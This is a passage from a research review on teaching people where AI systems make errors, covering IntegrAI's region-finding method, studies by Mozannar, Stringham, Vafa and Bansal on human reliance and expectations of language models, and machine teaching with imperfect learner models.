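A sharp edge makes such regions hard to search for, because moving the center slightly often changes nothing. IntegrAI therefore lets membership fade gradually near the edge and treats the limits on size and agreement as penalties, so that it can improve a region in small steps. It searches for one region for the rule "use the AI" and another for "ignore the AI", then adds the better one. It then corrects the habit using the rules found so far and repeats the search. This procedure is greedy selection applied to regions instead of examples.

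On the traffic photos, simulated people who followed ten of these regions made errors 17.8 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for three other methods. On three other collections of images and text, IntegrAI did at best slightly better than the closest competing method.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm could find regions they had planted, such as photos taken at night. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on photos of everyday objects and 0.02 on the traffic photos. Evidently, a region can reduce errors without matching a recognizable category, and such a region is hard to describe in words.

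### Writing the description

To describe a region, IntegrAI gives a language model the captions of 15 random cases from inside it and five from outside, and asks for a short summary that separates the two groups. It then places the summary in the embedding space and looks for two counterexamples, the outside case most similar to the summary and the inside case least similar to it. The language model uses both to write a new summary, and the process repeats.

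The paper illustrates this with photos of empty highways at night. The first summary included the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The program then found a counterexample outside the region, a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the summary described the highway as uncongested.

The examples from outside the set matter most. For a set of photos that all contained apples, the language model wrote "fruit" when given only those photos and "apple" when also given others for comparison. The contrasting pairs in the 2021 lessons had the same purpose, but people had to make the comparison themselves.

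### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. The first was the traffic light task, with 50 participants in each group and 20 photos per condition. The second used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the AI. Participants answered 15 questions per condition, drawn from 14 subjects on which the AI was unusually good, unusually bad or about average. In both tasks, participants could see the AI's answer and some supporting information, such as a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5-turbo.

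In each lesson, participants first answered a case from one region with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the recommendation, saw how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The traffic light task had ten regions and the MMLU task had seven.

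During the test, some participants also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI for each case. In the traffic light task, another group practiced on regions found by an older method, with feedback on their answers but no descriptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
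| AI alone | 79.0 (77.6–80.4) | 72.9 (71.7–74.1) |
| People alone | 78.5 (75.2–81.8) | 52.8 (48.5–57.1) |
| People with AI, no lesson | 77.2 (74.5–79.9) | 75.0 (71.7–78.3) |
| People with AI, IntegrAI lesson | 82.6 (80.1–85.1) | 74.4 (71.1–77.7) |
| Lesson and recommendations | 79.9 (77.2–82.6) | 73.7 (70.2–77.2) |
| Recommendations only | 81.4 (77.9–84.9) | 69.8 (66.3–73.3) |
| Practice with feedback only | 80.4 (77.7–83.1) | Not tested |

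On traffic lights, the lesson raised team accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Based on the standard errors, the true gain could be from about 1.6 to 9.2 points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.2 percent. People who had taken the lesson also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5 percent of photos instead of 16.5 percent, and decided about two seconds faster.

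It is less certain that the written rules caused the improvement. The group that only practiced did not improve significantly over the untaught group, which the researchers take as a sign that familiarity with the task was not the whole explanation. But the practice-only group's accuracy was only 2.2 points below the full-lesson group's, with an interval of about −1.5 to 5.9 for the difference.

People may have learned more from the example photos and the accuracy figures than from the descriptions, which were hard to apply. One region was described as city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather, and another as city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs. Almost any photo taken from a car would fit both. Several descriptions also mentioned traffic lights, so a participant would have had to solve the task to know whether they applied.

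People who had taken the lesson scored 82.6 percent without recommendations on the screen and 79.9 percent with them, when they used the AI on 66.5 percent of photos. This also suggests that the rules weren't the reason they had improved, because a reminder of the right rule should not have made them less accurate. The paper doesn't test the difference between the two scores, so it could be due to chance.

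The lesson made no clear difference on MMLU. The estimated effect is −0.6 points, with an interval from about −5.3 to 4.1, so a small benefit is possible. Recommendations without a lesson added six seconds per question and lowered accuracy by about 5 points, although the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. GPT-3.5-turbo was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there were fewer questions on which ignoring it would help. Some of its explanations also included a statement that it could not determine the answer, so people had a warning even without a lesson.

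Another possible reason is that the untaught group had already learned much of the lesson. Before the test, every participant saw a card with facts about the AI, including its accuracy by subject. The card for MMLU listed 86 percent for psychology and sociology, 85 percent for management and marketing, 60 percent for elementary math and 42 percent for global facts. Many of the regions covered the same subjects. The experiment therefore measured how much a lesson adds to a table of accuracy figures, which may be very little. A group without the card would have shown whether the card or the lesson helps.

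### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., December 2025) looked for other explanations of the MMLU result. The AI's errors may have formed no groups worth teaching, or IntegrAI may have failed to find or describe the groups that existed. People may also have learned where the AI fails without becoming more accurate themselves.

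To test the first explanation, they needed to define a group worth teaching. They used two measures for a group G:

coverage(G) = errors in G / all of the AI's errors

error ratio(G) = errors in G / correct answers in G

Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. A group of 60 cases contains 30 of the errors and 30 correct answers. The group's coverage is 30/200, or 15 percent, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1. A user who doesn't use the AI on this group will avoid 15 percent of the AI's errors and lose one correct answer for every error avoided.

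A good lesson needs both high coverage and a high error ratio. The group "all cases" has a coverage of 100 percent, but its error ratio is only 200/800, or 0.25, and it doesn't help users tell the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A group of three cases that the AI always gets wrong has an infinite error ratio but a coverage of only 1.5 percent, so a user who memorized it would rarely need it.

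Stringham and colleagues counted a group as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the AI was wrong at least one time in three. They note that the right threshold depends on the stakes. In medicine, one error in four cases may be worth a warning.

They then grouped questions by existing human labels. For MMLU, these were exam subjects. For MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school math problems, they were 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had two teachable groups in health, which covered 36.7 percent of its errors in that area. In math, every subject was a teachable group.

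The math result shows a weakness of the threshold. If an AI is wrong 40 percent of the time on every math subject, each subject has an error ratio of about 0.67 and counts as teachable. But a user gains nothing from learning the subjects separately, because "it is bad at math" covers them all. Comparing a group's error ratio with the ratio for all other cases would avoid this problem.

### Whether a program can find the groups

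Stringham and colleagues next tested whether IntegrAI and three other methods could find these groups without the labels. For the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o a list of the AI's errors and asked what the errors had in common. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). They averaged the highest rating for each group to get a method's score. A human judge gave almost the same ratings as o3-mini.

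IntegrAI scored between 2.4 and 3.25 across all tests, while the simple prompt ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 and usually scored higher. By the researchers' own check, a description rated 4 is detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important. For abstract algebra, a prompt-based description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups got a 4. IntegrAI's got a 3 because it referred only to complex problem-solving and logical reasoning.

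A method's score rises when it finds known groups but does not fall when it adds wrong descriptions. The score also puts IntegrAI at a disadvantage, because the algorithm was built to find cases where people and the AI differ, and here it had to find only the AI's errors.

Poor descriptions probably don't explain the 2023 MMLU result, though they may be a general problem for this kind of teaching. Mozannar and colleagues gave the algorithm the name of each question's subject, and most of its descriptions were clear, such as "questions related to psychology and neuroscience" and one about logical fallacies. However, the descriptions left out some of the AI's weakest subjects. According to the card, GPT-3.5-turbo scored below 45 percent on global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios, but the descriptions mentioned only global facts.

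### Predicting failure without having to fix it

The third explanation is that team accuracy, the measure Mozannar and colleagues had used, can fall even when a lesson teaches the user something true about the AI. Suppose the AI gets 42 percent of questions about global facts right, and a user working alone gets 40 percent. If the user learns that the AI is weak on these questions and stops relying on it for them, team accuracy falls from 42 to 40 percent.

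Stringham and colleagues instead measured failure anticipation, which is how accurately people predict whether the AI will be right or wrong. Participants read 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, practiced with feedback, and repeated the task with the same 20 questions in random order.

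Of the 20 participants, 18 improved (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which the researchers consider a large effect, and they conclude that teaching worked on MMLU after all. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with it gained 11.

The experiment had no untaught control group. Participants saw every question twice, so some of them may have improved because they had more time to think or had got used to the task. The researchers recruited participants from their own network, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after a pilot with six online workers produced only two sets of answers they trusted. People who know the researchers may want the teaching to work, and may try harder to apply a lesson than people who just want to finish.

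The scoring is a more specific problem. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct answer for them was "uncertain". Nobody chose it before the lesson, when participants had no descriptions to compare the questions with. Afterward, 63 percent of the answers to these five questions were correct. This shows that people could often tell when no description applied, but not that they could predict the AI.

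If the overall score includes these five questions, they alone raise it by about 16 points (5/20 × 63 = 15.75), which would be most, and perhaps all, of the reported gain. Across the 14 subjects in the study, weighted equally, average accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent. The table shows some of the subjects.

| Questions about | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
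| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| No matching description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

People did much better on subjects that the descriptions named. Of the ten subjects that improved or stayed the same, global facts had the largest gain, from 13 to 87 percent. People had hardly ever expected GPT-3.5-turbo to fail on that subject. Practice or a second look at the questions can't easily explain such a large gain. Whatever the average gain shows, a clear description of a topic did change what people expected of the AI on it.

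The declines are just as large. Before the lesson, participants expected the AI to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios, but afterward they expected it to fail on only three. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the description of sociology questions, on which the AI does well, to these questions too. Participants also seem to have applied a warning about mathematical questions to machine learning and statistics, and their scores there fell because they expected too many failures.

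In IntegrAI's learner model, people keep their habit when a case falls outside every region, but real participants stretched the nearest rule to cover such cases. Some people did the same with their own rules in 2021, extending a lesson about musicians to people in general. People can therefore still misjudge how far a lesson applies when it is written down. The teacher could reduce this problem by stating which neighboring topics a rule excludes, for example that the rule for sociology does not cover moral dilemmas.

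The result for machine learning is also odd because GPT-3.5-turbo got only 43 percent of that subject right in the 2023 study, so it was sensible to expect it to fail. Either the AI happened to get the test questions right, or the answer key was based on the regions taught in the lesson instead of the AI's actual answers. The paper describes the test as checking whether people chose the right option according to the lesson, which suggests the second explanation. To test whether people can predict the AI, and not only whether they learned the rule, researchers could ask new questions after the lesson and score the predictions only against the AI's answers.

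Failure anticipation is still worth measuring alongside team accuracy, because it can show that a lesson worked even when people have no better answer of their own. A user who knows that the AI is probably wrong can look the answer up or ask a colleague, which neither experiment allowed. But like fidelity, failure anticipation has to be reported separately for the AI's failures and successes, since people can score well on a reliable AI without anticipating any of its errors.

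### Fewer groups to teach

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are both old models, and what could be taught already differed between them. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo had five teachable groups, which covered 37.6 percent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2 percent. Stringham and colleagues excluded a standard with 0 percent accuracy from these counts as an outlier, although an area where an AI always fails would be the easiest to teach.

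Someone who learned the single rule for GPT-4o perfectly would still be unprepared for almost 89 percent of its errors, although one rule is easier to remember than five. Those errors lie in groups where the AI is usually right. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a user who avoids it gives up nine correct answers for each error avoided. "Check the answer" is therefore better advice for these groups than "don't use the AI", as long as checking takes less work than doing the task.

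No published study seems to have taught people the error regions of a model from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have continued to build tools that could supply the lessons. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches automatically for systematic patterns of failure instead of collecting single errors. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into categories described in plain language. These categories describe why an answer was wrong, but a user deciding beforehand whether to trust the AI needs to know which questions lead to wrong answers.

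People and newer models still make different errors, so combining their answers could still improve accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people got 62.5 percent of the test items right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3 percent. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, so always picking the better answer would have given 78 percent. But methods that chose between the two answers did little better overall than the more accurate source. If a program that has both answers can't reliably pick the right one, a short description of the AI's weak areas may not be enough for a person to do so.

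Some errors don't follow topics. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems so that the correct answer changed. People and language models could get one version right and the other wrong. The two versions have the same topic, so a description like "questions about cause and effect" would put them in the same region. Since people tended to make the same mistakes as the models, they would have trouble catching them.

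Other errors vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini the same tasks many times and divided each model's error into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. The varying part made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer.

Users can be taught where an AI is weak even if its errors are random. Suppose an AI is wrong half the time in each of two groups of questions. In the first, it always fails on the same half of the questions. In the second, it fails on each question half the time, at random. Both groups have an error ratio of 1, and "it is unreliable here" is a correct lesson for both. A more precise description could tell users which questions to worry about in the first group, but not in the second. There, users would do better to ask the AI the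 same question several times and be suspicious if the answers differ. A teacher who tests the AI only once on each question can't tell the two groups apart.

### How long a lesson stays true

Developers update AI systems often, and an update can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many language model updates, with rates above 60 percent in the worst cases. They were more common when the new version was only slightly better overall.

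Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of these. After an update, one model changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

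They also looked for signs that could predict which answers would flip. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted flips best. On harder math and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text often helped. No sign worked best for every task or every update. Larger commercial models may behave differently, and their users usually can't see the probabilities most of these signs depend on.

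Suppose an update halves the errors of the AI that made 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The group of 60 cases that the user learned to avoid, half of which were errors, now contains six errors and 54 correct answers. Its error ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.11, so a user who still follows the rule gives up nine correct answers for every error avoided. If 5 percent of the 800 answers that were right before the update are now wrong, those 40 new errors make up 40 percent of the updated AI's errors.

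The teacher therefore has to test the AI again after each update, and may have to test the users too. People who took the earlier lesson now habitually ignore the AI in the group of 60, as they were taught. A teacher who reused the original measurements from untaught people could conclude that the users already rely on the AI there and leave the group out of the new lesson. With new measurements, IntegrAI's gain formula would show that the old rule now causes errors, and the group would be among the first to teach again, with the opposite advice.

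## What people infer from one AI answer about the next

Stringham and colleagues' participants seem to have expected GPT-3.5-turbo to be good at moral dilemmas after reading that it was good at sociology. Every lesson about an AI relies on inferences like this, because people see only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured such inferences directly, without trying to teach anything.

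### Before and after one answer

Participants first estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The survey did not name the model. Vafa and colleagues call the way people arrive at the second estimate the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief that the AI f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to question x′. The change in belief is

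Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

For example, someone might give an AI a 60 percent chance of answering a question about metabolism correctly. If they then see it get a chemistry question wrong and lower their estimate to 40 percent, Δ is −20 percentage points.

The 16,347 questions came from the 57 subjects of MMLU and from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be hard for language models. Participants came from Prolific, a website for online studies, and each judged 15 pairs of questions. For most pairs drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. This fits the radius model of Mozannar and colleagues, in which people apply a lesson only to similar cases.

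To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would have an effect, and used mostly those pairs in the next. They collected 18,480 responses this way, plus a test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

Mistakes affected people's estimates more than successes did. On random pairs, BERT's predicted chance that people would change their estimate averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. If an AI correctly answers a basic question about colors, people are unlikely to change what they expect of it on a complex chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the color question wrong.

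A learner who thinks in terms of general ability would do the same. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be weak, average or strong, with these chances of answering correctly:

| Ability of the AI | Color question | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 5% |
| Average | 95% | 40% |
| Strong | 99% | 90% |

The user initially gives the AI a 45 percent chance of answering the chemistry question correctly. By Bayes' rule, this rises to only 51 percent if the AI gets the color question right but falls to 11 percent if the AI gets it wrong. The radius model can't represent this difference, because in that model whether a lesson applies depends on how similar the two questions are, not on whether the AI succeeded or failed.

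*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes people's beliefs about an AI with item response theory, which explains test results by the test taker's ability and the difficulty of each question. The paper also examines how people's views of their own ability influence what they expect of the AI. This is one way belief projection could arise, since people who find chemistry hard may assume that an AI does too.

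### Predicting which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues tested how well several programs predicted whether people would change their estimate for a pair of questions. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a program scores a random pair that changed people's minds higher than a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis for the prediction | AUC |
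|---|---|
| Whether the earlier answer was right | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| Embeddings of the two questions | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 (13B), trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo, shown ten examples | 0.54 |

BERT's result shows that people's inferences follow patterns that a program can learn from the text of the questions. But BERT would probably score below 0.81 on ordinary pairs. Two-thirds of the test set came from the 1 percent of pairs that the selection program rated most likely to change people's minds, and the rest came from the 1 percent it rated least likely. Such extremes are easier to tell apart. The selection program was also a version of BERT, so the choice of pairs may have favored BERT over its competitors.

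Vafa and colleagues suggest that language models lose some of the information needed for this task as they get larger, although they add that other prompts might help. Their comparison of models is weak evidence for this, because BERT and Llama-2 were trained on thousands of responses while GPT-4 was given ten. The larger of the two Llama-2 versions also did better than the smaller one.

The result for embeddings matters most for machine teaching, because Mozannar and colleagues used distances between embeddings to decide how far people would apply a lesson. Here, a program that used embeddings did no better than one that was given only whether the earlier answer was right and whether the questions came from the same task. Other embeddings might do better, and the program did not use distances directly. Still, people's inferences depend on things that were hard to extract from these embeddings.

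### One example, two lessons

One pair of questions in the survey shows how a person and an embedding could give different results. The first question gives someone's income and spending and asks for the marginal propensity to consume, and the second is a sum with several negative numbers. People who saw an AI answer the economics question correctly became more confident that it could do the sum. Llama-2 (70B) got the economics question right and the sum wrong.

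Suppose a teacher shows the economics question to convey that the user should let the AI answer similar ones. The embedding model places it near other texts about economics, while the user sees it as a calculation. The test has 20 questions about central banks, which involve no calculation, and 20 sums. In this invented example, the similarities to the economics question and the results are as follows:

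| | Central banks | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity according to the embedding | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Similarity according to the user | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers by the AI | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct answers by the user alone | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Without a lesson, the user answers all 40 questions and gets 28 right. The teacher assumes that the user will apply the lesson wherever the similarity is above 0.7. It therefore predicts that the user will defer to the AI on central banks and still do the sums, which would give 38 correct answers. The real user has the same threshold but judges similarity differently, so they defer on the sums and answer the questions about central banks themselves. The team gets 10 of the 40 questions right.

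A different threshold would not fix this. The user considers the sums more similar to the example than the questions about central banks, so any threshold low enough to include central banks also includes the sums. Greedy selection won't correct the mistake either. The most useful second example would be a sum that the AI gets wrong, because the user would then go back to doing the sums themselves and recover 18 correct answers. But the modeled user already does the sums, so the teacher calculates that this example has no benefit and shows something else.

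Some people in the survey explained their estimates in ways that match this user. One wrote that a question was "just math", so the AI should know the answer. Others reasoned about how easy a question was or whether the AI could find the answer online. A teacher could try to account for such reasons by replacing the embedding distance with a program trained on people's belief changes, as BERT was. The program would also need to predict the direction and size of each change, because the test only measured whether people changed their estimate.

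### Confidence in a more capable AI

A more capable AI can be harder to use well if its abilities don't match what people infer. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two AIs that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user might rely on the first AI only for arithmetic and on the second for all three subjects. If the user has ten questions in each subject, they get 10 right answers and no wrong ones from the first AI, and 20 right and 10 wrong from the second. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is worse off with the second AI.

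To compare real AIs, the researchers scored people's beliefs with

ℓ(y, b) = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the AI answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. High belief raises the score when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, and α is the weight on the AI's mistakes. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the AI only if b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99. The researchers averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions and divided the average by the highest possible value.

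They tested Alpaca (7B), three sizes of Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B), StripedHyena Nous (7B), Mistral Instruct (7B), GPT-3.5 turbo and GPT-4. The table shows four of the eight.

| AI | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

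GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. Plausibly, an AI that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to expect correct answers, even to questions it will get wrong.

However, the differences at the 99 percent threshold are very small. With so much weight on mistakes, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the AI got wrong. People's estimated confidence on those questions was therefore roughly 62 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. Among 500 sampled pairs, a gap this small could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated these beliefs using BERT and the average estimates people had given after right and wrong answers, rather than asking people directly about each AI.

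Dividing by the highest possible value also removes much of the advantage of making fewer mistakes. Suppose one AI fails on 20 of 100 questions and another on 60, and people rely on each in proportion to their confidence. If their confidence is 62 percent for the first AI and 61 percent for the second, they would accept about 12 wrong answers from the first and 37 from the second. The result is stronger evidence that people have trouble recognizing which questions a capable AI will fail on than that a weaker AI would be safer.

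In a smaller comparison, participants judged answers to questions about high school chemistry and logical deduction without knowing whether they came from people or language models. Participants' expectations matched people's performance better than the models'. When participants were more confident about a person's next answer, that person was more often right, but the relationship was less clear for the models.

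All eight AIs came out in 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models fail on different questions. People's expectations may also have changed as they gained experience with AI, and Vafa and colleagues give this as a reason to collect new data over time. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) studies the related question of how errors on easier and harder tasks affect people's reliance on AI.

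### Simple and consistent errors

People can infer little from a single answer, but those who work with an AI every day see hundreds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what people learn from such experience, without anyone choosing the examples for them, about an AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

Participants worked on a simulated assembly line and decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's advice when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off when

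4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 80 percent. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. The only way to earn much was to learn when Marvin failed.

In one condition, Marvin failed on small circles of any color. Bansal and colleagues traced the decisions of one worker, who first learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned not to trust it on those either. She made another mistake on a small red circle before she stopped trusting Marvin on all small circles. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

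A teacher could have taught her the same rule with four examples, if she considered only rules that combine particular values of size, shape and color. Failures on a small red circle and a small blue circle show that color is irrelevant. Successes on a large circle and a small square show that both size and shape matter.

The worker's first rule was too narrow, while some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study wrote rules that were too broad. A learner model with one fixed degree of similarity cannot describe both, and the worker's rule changed as she gained experience.

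Bansal and colleagues hired 25 Mechanical Turk workers for each condition and varied how complicated Marvin's errors were. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features, because they had more possible explanations to consider.

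Earnings are an imperfect measure of learning here. If all objects are equally common, red squares make up a quarter of them, and red squares and small circles together make up half. A perfect player would then average 3 cents per object in the first case and 2 in the second. The lower earnings show that the second rule is harder to learn only if Marvin's overall accuracy was the same in both conditions, which researchers can arrange in the game. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, which may have made people look like better learners than they were.

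They then made the errors less consistent. In three conditions, Marvin failed only on objects in its error region, but not always on all of them. In a fourth, it sometimes failed on other objects too. The table also shows the average value of accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the payoffs.

| Errors inside the region | Errors outside it | Value of accepting inside | Value of accepting outside | Share of workers choosing the best action |
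|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

In all four conditions, the best strategy is to compute inside the region and accept outside it. If Marvin fails only inside the region, a worker can find the rule by looking for what the failures have in common. This no longer works in the last condition, because Marvin also makes errors outside the region, about 35 percent of the total if the region contains a quarter of all objects. The consistent learner of Goldman and Kearns would do even worse than people, because one such error would make it discard the right rule permanently.

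In the last condition, the workers also had less reason to care where Marvin failed. Computing every answer would have cost them only 1 cent for each object outside the region, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Some of them may have understood roughly where Marvin failed and still preferred to avoid the occasional loss of 16 cents.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate AI if people can learn its errors more easily. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes the same suggestion after a study with a combat game. The AI in the game stopped attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood such a rule knew when not to use the AI. They could also move their own units to draw the enemies elsewhere, so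 that the AI worked again. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

### A learner who prefers simple rules

A worker in Bansal and colleagues' study eventually replaced two rules, about small red circles and small blue circles, with one shorter rule. Engineers simplify logical formulas the same way using a Karnaugh map, a grid in which neighboring cells differ in only one feature. If two neighboring cells have the same label, that feature makes no difference there, and the formula can leave it out.

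Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching when Humans Are (Not) Informed about the Irrelevant Features*, assume that people simplify rules like this. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Their AI is a neural network that labels pictures of letters according to a logical rule about which letters are present. A master's thesis from the same project, *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), presented a first version of the system.

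A preference for simple rules can make a teaching set much smaller. With three letters, A, B and C, there are eight combinations of letters and 256 ways to label them. A learner with no preference would need to see all eight combinations. But if the learner always adopts the rule that fits the examples and mentions the fewest letters, two examples are enough to teach that the AI says "yes" whenever there is an A: a picture with only an A, labeled "yes", and an empty picture, labeled "no". No other rule about a single letter fits both.

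People may have a different idea of what is simple. "There is a letter in the picture" also fits both examples, and most people would find it at least as simple as "there is an A", even though its formula is longer because it has to mention A, B and C. A teacher who suspects that people have this rule in mind can add a picture with a B, labeled "no".

Researchers in explainable AI often have to choose between a simple explanation and one that matches the AI more closely. Håvardstun and colleagues apply this trade-off to examples, weighing their complexity against the fidelity people reach after seeing them. They measure a picture's complexity by the number of letters it contains.

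Suppose the AI says "yes" to pictures with an A unless they also contain a B. Half of all pictures contain an A, and one in ten of those also contains a B. The two examples above still teach "there is an A", which predicts the AI's answer correctly on 95 percent of pictures, and they contain only one letter. Adding a picture with both A and B, labeled "no", teaches the exact rule and raises fidelity to 100 percent, but the examples then contain three letters. The teacher should add the picture only if five more percentage points of fidelity are worth two more letters to look at.

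People in the studies identified the rules more successfully from the chosen examples than from random ones. This supports the method as a whole more than the assumption that people prefer simple rules, because well-chosen examples could also help people who prefer other rules. A more direct test of that assumption would compare these examples with ones chosen for a learner with no preference for simplicity.

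The letters in the pictures could also vary in size and angle. If the first picture has a large A labeled "yes" and the second has a small B labeled "no", the AI might be responding to the letter or to its size, and both rules are equally simple. The teacher can show a small A as well, or tell people that size doesn't matter. Håvardstun and colleagues studied the effect of telling people about the essential features. This information removes wrong rules without using any examples.

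In Khan and colleagues' model, information like this also moves the best first pair of examples from near the ends of the scale to the boundary.

Lage and colleagues found with their colored grid, however, that people don't always believe an instruction that certain features are irrelevant. If a teacher gives that instruction and then removes rules about those features from the hypothesis space, it will not choose examples that contradict those rules.

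## Teaching when the model of the learner is wrong

The teacher's hypothesis space is wrong if it omits a rule that people still believe. The teacher can also misjudge how likely people think each rule is, how readily they give one up, or which cases look alike to them. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, calculated how much harm such mistakes can do.

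### Misjudging beliefs and misjudging speed

Their learner is a simpler version of the noisy worker in STRICT. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's weight by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. A rate of 1 eliminates the rule at once, while a rate of 0.5 halves its weight. The teacher stops when it calculates that the learner's expected error is at most ε.

Mistakes about the learner's prior do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of each rule's starting probability is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, the learner's error after the lesson is at most

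ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If a teacher aims for an error of 5 percent and the estimates are up to 20 percent off in either direction, the learner's error will be at most 7.5 percent. If the estimates are up to 80 percent off, the limit rises to 45 percent. There is no limit when the teacher has the wrong hypothesis space and gives a probability of zero to a rule that the learner believes, because that estimate is 100 percent too low (δ₁ = 1).

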